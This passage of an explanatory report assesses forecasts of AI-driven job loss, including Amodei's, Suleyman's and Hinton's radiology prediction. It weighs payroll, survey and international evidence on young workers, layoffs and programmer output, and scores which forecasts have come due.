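Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, made a bolder claim in February 2026, but about tasks. Olson quotes him as saying that "most if not all" professional tasks would be automated within 18 months, or by about August 2027. If he meant that AI will be able to do the tasks, the forecast covers only *a*. Even if he were completely right, labour demand would fall by only 5% with 10% of firms adopting AI and half the time saved becoming fewer hours. If he meant that firms will have handed the tasks over to AI, he was also predicting extremely fast adoption. Headlines that change his "tasks" to "jobs" obscure the difference between these two meanings.

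### Do forecasters and economists agree?

Several groups have given dates for something close to Suleyman's milestone.

| Forecaster | What AI would be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most or all professional tasks | By about August 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
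| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | At least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a top professional | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Suleyman's milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the others because he allowed for exceptions, but that can't explain why his date is more than 20 years earlier than the one from the institute's experts. Those experts have underestimated AI on benchmarks before, so their date may well be too late, but only the AI Futures Project gives much support to Suleyman's date.

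All four are best read as forecasts of ability, so even a forecaster who trusts the earliest date still has to estimate *b* and *c* to forecast employment.

An MIT study found that AI could already do the work of 11.7% of the US labour market, according to the Miami Herald, which cites CNBC. If 40% of firms adopted AI and turned half the time saved into reduced hours, demand for labour would fall by 2.3%. If every firm adopted it and cut every hour it could, demand would fall by the full 11.7%, enough to raise unemployment from 4% to about 15% if nobody found other work. Existing AI could therefore in principle put unemployment in the middle of Amodei's range, but only with complete adoption and no growth in demand.

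Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Fortune (2026) presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had repeated his warning in January but whose framing had shifted considerably over the past year. McCrory and Amodei can both be right, since McCrory described the past and Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. But McCrory's finding counts against the earliest dates in that forecast.

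### When people act on the forecast

A forecast of job loss can lead employers to cut jobs even if AI can't yet do the work. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were betting on AI companies' predictions, and that some were already having to backtrack. Olson reports that in a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, many had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do, while only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they had put to use. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service staff with AI, then had to rehire people when quality fell.

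Layoffs like these make the forecasts harder to judge. If an executive dismisses staff after reading that AI will soon replace them, the dismissals will look like early confirmation of the forecast, and other executives may follow. A count of layoffs blamed on AI combines these cases with those where AI really does the work.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, accept that AI can now do long, complex tasks, but they worry that frightening essays pressure legislators to restrict it. They want wider access to AI and tax credits for training workers. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone, but they find this hard to accept because he opened his essay with a pandemic.

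Many workers already feared losing their jobs to AI. In a survey of 12,000 people around the world for the consultancy Mercer's 2026 report on employment trends, 40% of employees did, up from 28% in 2024, according to the Miami Herald. But someone can reasonably fear losing a job without expecting to, for example if they think there is a 10% chance of it in the next five years. The poll gives neither a probability nor a date.

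Between the two surveys, AI products improved, but people also read forecasts like Amodei's and saw companies blame AI for layoffs. Any of these could have contributed to the 12-point rise. An experiment could separate the effect of using a product from that of reading a forecast. Researchers could show some workers a forecast that AI will do their job by 2028, show others one that says 2050, and give a third group a few hours with the best current agent. They would then ask everyone how likely they think they are to lose their job, by when, and whether they plan to save more or retrain. If only the third group changed its plans, that would show that using the product affects plans more than reading a date does.

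## Have jobs been lost at the pace forecast?

Most forecasts of job loss from AI run to 2027 or later, but the ten years allowed by one famous forecast have passed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Radiologists are still in demand and very well paid. The evidence on newer AI is less clear. Mass unemployment has not appeared, but fewer young people now work in some office jobs, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

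### Radiologists after ten years

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. The logic seemed clear, because deep learning had just become very good at recognising what is in a picture, and radiologists interpret medical images.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would read scans better than radiologists, from his advice to stop training them. The prediction is hard to score because Hinton didn't specify a kind of scan or a test. Radiology adopted AI earlier than other medical fields, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, though combining doctors and software has not been easy. Hinton now says AI makes radiologists more efficient and more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

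The advice was wrong. The number of radiologists is growing steadily, and their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, Smithsonian magazine reports. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The American College of Radiology expects growth until 2055, according to a New York Times article cited in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

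Hinton told the Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so AI that reads images well can do only part of their job. Demand also grew, which the radiologists CNN interviewed attribute to an ageing population and doctors' greater use of scans in diagnosis. If AI cuts the time per scan by 20%, a hospital that orders 25% more scans still needs as many radiologists.

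Hinton's advice also depended on a much longer forecast than his prediction did. A doctor writing in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke in 2016, and eight years later was in the second year of specialist training. A student like that needed to know whether hospitals would need radiologists in the 2030s and for decades afterwards, which even a correct forecast about image reading in 2021 would not have shown.

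### A gap among young workers

The most discussed evidence on newer AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and divides them into five groups.

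Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as the number of their less exposed peers. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

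Older workers show no similar gap. Employment rose about 6% across the sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Employment fell where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where they use it mainly to assist their work.

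On the study's current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. It grew by about half a point a month up to July and slightly more slowly afterwards, with no visible jump during the winter when many programmers adopted coding agents. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but these aren't comparable with the 19% and don't show an acceleration, because they came from a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm.

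Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and list several weaknesses. The employment gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, they trace that discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

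The early part of the gap is especially hard to attribute to AI. According to Employ America, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used it. Workers may have used chatbots without telling anyone, and firms may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do. Still, with so few firms reporting that they used AI, it is unlikely to be the only cause of a change that began around the end of 2022.

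### Was it remote work?

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains much of what others attribute to AI. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they considered exposure to AI alone, a large difference (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. The same difference in suitability for remote work, also considered alone, predicted about the same fall. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often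 indistinguishable from zero.

The correlation between the two rankings of occupations is 0.77, high enough that a study of AI alone could give misleading results. If remote work lowered the junior share by 5 points and AI had no effect, a study that measured only AI exposure would still find a fall of roughly 0.77 × 5, or nearly 4 points.

Economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which helps the case that AI didn't cause the decline. According to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026), researchers at the New York Fed link jobs that people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

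Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, partly using Lambert and Schindler's own data. They add that remote work does not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks. The two teams also use different measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of hiring up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler accept that AI could still have strong effects on the labour market.

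Remote work and AI could each explain part of the loss of junior jobs. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine can handle. If so, remote work made it easier for AI to replace junior workers later, and any calculation that treats the two as separate causes would misstate how much each contributed.

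### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried in 2026 that the year's new graduates could face their highest unemployment "in years". Within months, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

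Young graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

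This can be true alongside the 19% gap, because a graduate who can't find a programming job may take a different one. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and then 10 move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 people, a gap of 18%, and nobody is unemployed. The ADP data don't show how many people did this, but total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. An unemployment rate doesn't measure the loss to someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop.

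The household survey could also miss a modest effect because few of its respondents are recent graduates. It is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market but weak evidence against a slow decline. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, which suggests that much of the weakness has causes other than AI.

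### Outside the United States

The ifo Institute in Munich published the figures most like the American ones on 9 November 2026. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Over the same period, total employment grew 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and shrank 6.4% in the least exposed. The institute warns that smaller age groups and longer education may explain part of the fall among the young. The 14% fall should be compared with the American fall of 11% rather than the 19% gap.

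Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect of AI on young people across the 27 member states up to 2025. The rate at which people aged 15 to 29 started jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For people aged 30 to 49 it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional fall. Of recently hired young people, 30.3% went into occupations that use AI heavily, up from 27.7% in 2019.

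Canadian data give even less support to the idea that AI is behind weak youth hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports Statistics Canada's hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. Hiring in jobs heavy on coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many people then.

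Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. On average, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire a larger number of experienced staff to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

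In an experiment within the survey, each manager imagined a long-term need for extra staff, either for standardised tasks or for complex ones that require judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the tasks were complex. So the threat to a junior job seems to depend on its tasks, at least in the view of the managers who decide whether to hire.

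### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 job cuts that US companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). That total is a little over 0.1% of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend since 2022. The two figures cover different periods, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

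Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings reflect which large companies announced cuts each month and what reasons they chose to give, rather than changes in AI's ability to replace people. The counts also omit jobs that firms don't refill when people leave, which seems to be how most of the adjustment happens.

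People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which 11% of employers that had adopted AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year, while more than three times as many had added staff. Only a fraction of those making cuts named AI as a major reason. The survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it.

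### More code, but not much more software

AI agents work best at programming, so that field should show early how better AI leads to job losses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check) each engineer completed per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average one.

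The company's records cover 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, because He and colleagues compare each developer with coworkers in the same month, which removes changes that affected everyone. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

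Although individual programmers saw a visible jump, most of the company's gain built up slowly as people used the tools more. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both came out during the study, but He and colleagues couldn't measure a jump from either release. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, they found an equally large jump.

The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes that had to be undone did not become more common, though this measure would miss some kinds of defect.

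The same figures suggest that the company did not use the gain to cut staff. If total output tripled while output per developer doubled, about 1.5 times as many people as before must have been writing code. Some were probably managers who had written little code until AI made it easier.

Customers of other firms have seen less of the benefit. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the 180% increase led to only about 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total usage did not rise.

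Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. At 0, the two would be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. A simple formula with this elasticity, which gives the two equal weight, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work that AI speeds up and H is the human work around it, such as deciding what to build and checking it. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) and H stays the same, output rises by 24%, not far from the 30% increase in releases that the researchers observed. If A became infinite, output would still rise by only 26%.

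Under this formula, a much better coding model would hardly change anything, and employment would be safe for as long as people do the rest of the work. The formula's weak point is its assumption that H stays human. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within months. If AI can review well, the bottleneck moves elsewhere or disappears, and the past relationship between code and software is no longer a reliable basis for forecasts.

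The number of firms using AI also limits job losses. By late 2026, 25% of US business establishments used AI, according to Goldman Sachs' reading of the Census Bureau's survey. This isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure of 3.7%, because in November 2025 the bureau widened its question to cover AI use in any business function. In the earlier formula for labour demand, if AI can do 60% of an occupation's tasks, 25% of firms use it and half the time saved goes to cutting hours, demand falls by 7.5%. The real effect is probably smaller, since a business counts as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot. But the survey counts establishments rather than workers, so the effect could be larger if large establishments, which employ far more people, are more likely to use AI.

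### Which forecasts have fallen due?

| Forecast | What would settle it | Latest reading | Falls due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Number of radiologists | Growing | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
| Fink, 2026: new graduates' unemployment could be the highest in years | Their unemployment rate in summer | No spike | August 2026 | Did not happen |
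| Amodei, 2025: unemployment of 10–20% | US unemployment rate | 4% in November 2026 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date missed, otherwise cannot yet be judged |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs could go | Employment of people aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 11% below November 2022 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Earliest date missed, otherwise cannot yet be judged |
| Suleyman, 2026: most or all professional tasks automated | Share of such tasks that AI does | No agreed measure | About August 2027 | Cannot yet be judged |
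| German managers, 2026: less hiring because of AI | Hiring at their firms | None yet | Mid-2028 | Cannot yet be judged |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics: 5% more jobs in radiology | Employment in radiology | Growing | 2034 | Cannot yet be judged |

Fink and Amodei both said "could", so no outcome would strictly prove either of them wrong. The measure for entry-level jobs is only a proxy, because not everyone aged 22 to 25 is in an entry-level office job. Much of the 11% fall also came before Amodei spoke.

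The lack of large job losses so far is weak evidence about losses in 2028 or 2030, because they could start small and grow quickly. If losses doubled every year and reached 16% of all jobs in 2030, they would be at 1% in 2026, which economists could easily mistake for a mild slowdown. Unemployment can also rise quickly, as it did in the financial crisis, when it went from 5% to 10% in less than two years.

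Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to very large job losses by 2030. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the job market would still look calm at the end of 2026 if her forecast is right, and a 95% chance if it is wrong, since an ordinary recession could still occur. After seeing a calm 2026, she should lower her estimate only from 25% to 22%. If she had instead expected the same losses by the end of 2027, she might have given only a 20% chance to such a calm 2026, and her estimate should fall to 7%. A calm 2026 is therefore much stronger evidence against forecasts of large losses by 2027 than against forecasts of the same losses by 2030.

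*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses US business records going back to 1978 to compare jobs at existing firms with jobs at firms founded later, and argues that job losses appear before new jobs do. If AI follows this pattern, the first clear data will make its effect on jobs look worse than it turns out to be.

Some statements about AI and jobs set no date by which they can be checked. Bill Gates wrote that he was especially worried about young people, who will find "fewer entry-level openings". He gave no number or date in that remark, so any fall in openings, however small or late, would fit it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and no layoff can disprove that claim as long as new jobs might still come. Hinton's later view that he was right about the direction has the same problem.

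A testable version of Gates' worry might be that, by June 2028, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI will be at least 30% below its November 2022 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their figures every month, so anyone could check. But to test whether AI caused the fall, the forecaster would also have to say in advance how to separate its effect from those of remote work, interest rates and other changes after the pandemic. Economists have not agreed on how to do that even for past years.
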